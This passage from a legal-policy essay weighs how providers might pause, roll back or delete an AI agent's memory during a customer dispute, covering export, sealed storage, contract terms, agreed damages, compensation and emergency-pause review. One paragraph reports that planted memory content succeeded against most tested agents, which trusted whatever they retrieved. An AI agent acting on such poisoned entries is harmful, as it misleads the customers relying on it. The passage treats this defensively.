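If the wholesaler has its own copy of the memory and skill files, it can no longer object that the provider is destroying the only one. But copies do not move easily between systems. Munirathinam notes that each memory framework stores records differently, and that one of them, Cognee, hides the identifiers an outside program would need to delete a single record. *memorywire* proposes a common format for five operations, including remembering and forgetting. Its reference version passed 68 of 80 compatibility checks across five storage systems and skipped the other 12. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) points out that one model can interpret another's notes differently, so a new agent may behave differently even with a perfect copy.

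The main danger is still that the fault moves with the files. Another provider's agent would probably trust the false supplier record, because it would look like any other entry. *AgentCanary* (2026) reports that harmful content planted in memory worked against most of the models it tested, and that many agents seemed to trust whatever they retrieved. A text-only export can make this worse, because it drops any label marking an entry as false or withdrawn.

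The old provider could attach a list of suspect entries, and the new one could quarantine the imported memory until somebody has checked it. Ding and colleagues recommend this kind of quarantine for new memories, but hardly any of the systems they surveyed have one. Neither precaution works if nobody has found the fault yet, or if the customer hides it.

Sealed storage suits people, such as litigants, who need the state preserved but not running. The provider encrypts an offline copy and leaves it unused, much as Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models. The provider could share control of the copy with an independent custodian so that no one can quietly reopen it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a similar control for important actions and compares it to a bank account that needs two signatures.

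A sealed copy can still be stolen, and people described in it may ask for their data to be erased. The copy also preserves the fault, so a court that released it to the wholesaler could let experts inspect it but forbid anyone to run it until an engineer had removed the false record.

### Contract terms

A contract can let the provider suspend an agent immediately on reasonable suspicion, but require the provider to offer the customer a copy of the agent's memory and consider a narrower repair before rolling back or deleting that memory. The customer could then hardly claim that a justified suspension breached the contract. The contract would not bind outsiders, such as a court that wants evidence kept.

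English courts may also examine how the provider uses its power. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that an employer had to act rationally and in good faith when deciding a question under a contract. A court might apply the same standard to a provider that called an agent dangerous during a dispute over prices.

UK payment rules offer a model for notice periods. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks and payment companies must usually give 90 days' notice before they close a customer's account, and explain why. They can act faster in some cases, such as suspected serious crime. An agent contract could require 30 days' notice for a routine deletion and none for a pause during a suspected fraud. The provider might falsely claim an emergency to avoid giving notice, so the contract could require it to send its evidence within two days.

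Agreed damages fix in advance what the provider will pay for a stop. Since full compensation usually makes a provider wait too long, the sum should be lower than the wholesaler's loss, *W*. In the threshold model, the payment that leads to the best decision is

*C* = *s*(*V* + *W*) − *V*,

where *s* is again the provider's share of the harm and *V* is its own loss from the stop.

| Act | Wholesaler's loss | Best payment if the provider bears 40% of the harm | Best payment if it bears 80% |
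|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day pause | $10,000 | $2,800 | $7,600 |
| Rollback to month 8 | $60,000 | $12,000 | $44,000 |
| Deletion | $150,000 | $30,000 | $110,000 |

These payments fall well short of the wholesaler's losses, so it might demand a lower price or buy insurance. The parties would also have to guess *s*. English courts enforce an agreed sum unless it is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest. But they might treat a low sum as a cap on the provider's liability and ask whether the cap was reasonable.

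### Compensation without a veto

A statute could let everyone with an interest in an agent's state claim money when the agent is stopped, but not obtain an injunction to prevent the stop. Animal-disease law in Great Britain works roughly like this. When officials kill healthy birds to contain avian flu, the farmer can't veto the cull but receives the value of the birds. The farmer gets nothing for birds that are already sick, which gives farmers a reason to report an outbreak early. Under a similar rule for agents, interest holders would receive compensation for sound memory but not for the false supplier record or anything derived from it.

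The government pays the farmer, which avoids a problem with making providers pay. If the provider bore 40% of the harm and paid the wholesaler $30,000 for deleting its memory, an industry fund could pay the remaining $120,000 of the wholesaler's loss, fully compensating it while leaving the provider with the right incentive to delete.

An agent's memory would be hard to value because it has no regular market price. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the British government introduced standard payments to speed up the slaughter of livestock, and the National Audit Office found that these payments helped push valuations up. Full compensation would also give customers less reason to keep backups. People attached to a companion agent would find money a poor substitute for it.

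### Immunity for stopping in good faith

Immunity would largely remove the provider's fear of being sued. In the British case *Shah v HSBC*, a customer claimed more than $300 million from a bank that had delayed his payments while it reported suspected money laundering. The bank won in 2012, but only after proving at trial that its suspicion was genuine. In 2015 Parliament protected people who make such reports in good faith from civil claims. A similar law could protect a provider that pauses an agent because of an honest suspicion.

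The main objection is that a provider with immunity could ignore its customer's loss and delete memory too readily. It could also use safety as a pretext for dropping customers who cost too much to serve.

The way American health insurers cancelled policies is a warning. They could cancel a policy if they found a mistake in the customer's application, and sometimes did so after the customer had fallen ill. A congressional investigation reported in 2009 that three insurers had cancelled about 20,000 policies over five years, which saved them at least $300 million. Congress then limited such cancellations to fraud and intentional misstatements.

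Immunity would be safer if it covered only revocation and pauses, because a customer whose agent is wrongly paused doesn't lose the agent's memory. Lawmakers could also deny immunity to providers that refuse an export or don't record their reasons when they act.

### Safety exceptions and emergency pauses

If lawmakers recognised an agent's memory as property, they could also state in the law that ownership does not prevent necessary safety measures. Product recalls show why a safety shutdown can't always wait for the owner's consent. After Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones caught fire in 2016, the company offered refunds or exchanges and later issued an update that stopped phones in the United States from charging. The mobile network Verizon initially refused to distribute the update because some customers had no other phone to use in an emergency over the holidays.

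Verizon's objection was also about safety. Stopping an agent that orders hospital supplies could hurt people too. An exception could cover only serious harm and require the provider to take the least destructive action that removes the danger. But lawmakers could not list every danger in advance, and a provider might describe an unprofitable service as unsafe.

A law could instead allow a short emergency pause of an AI agent, followed by a review. Similarly, when an EU bank is failing, the authorities can suspend many of its payments until midnight at the end of the next business day. A legal challenge does not automatically halt their decisions. Creditors who end up worse off than they would have been in an ordinary insolvency can claim the difference.

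For agents, the provider might have to explain a pause within two days and, after ten days, either restart the agent or persuade an independent reviewer to extend the pause. A customer could claim compensation for the difference if it ended up worse off than the narrowest adequate repair would have left it.

Under British product-safety law, officials can ban the supply of suspect goods for up to six months, but they must compensate an innocent owner if the goods turn out not to break any safety rule. Making AI providers pay compensation for mistakenly pausing an agent would discourage careless pauses, but also justified ones when the evidence was still weak.

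Review may also come too late to undo a permanent act. In March 2023 the Swiss financial regulator ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16.5 billion francs of bonds during the bank's rescue. A Swiss court ruled the order unlawful in October 2025, and the regulator said it would appeal. This is a reason to limit emergency powers over agents to pausing them, and to allow deletion only after review.

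A provider could still abuse a power to pause an agent by renewing the pause until an unwanted customer gave up and left. Lawmakers could discourage this by suspending the customer's fees during a pause and requiring the reviewer to approve every renewal.
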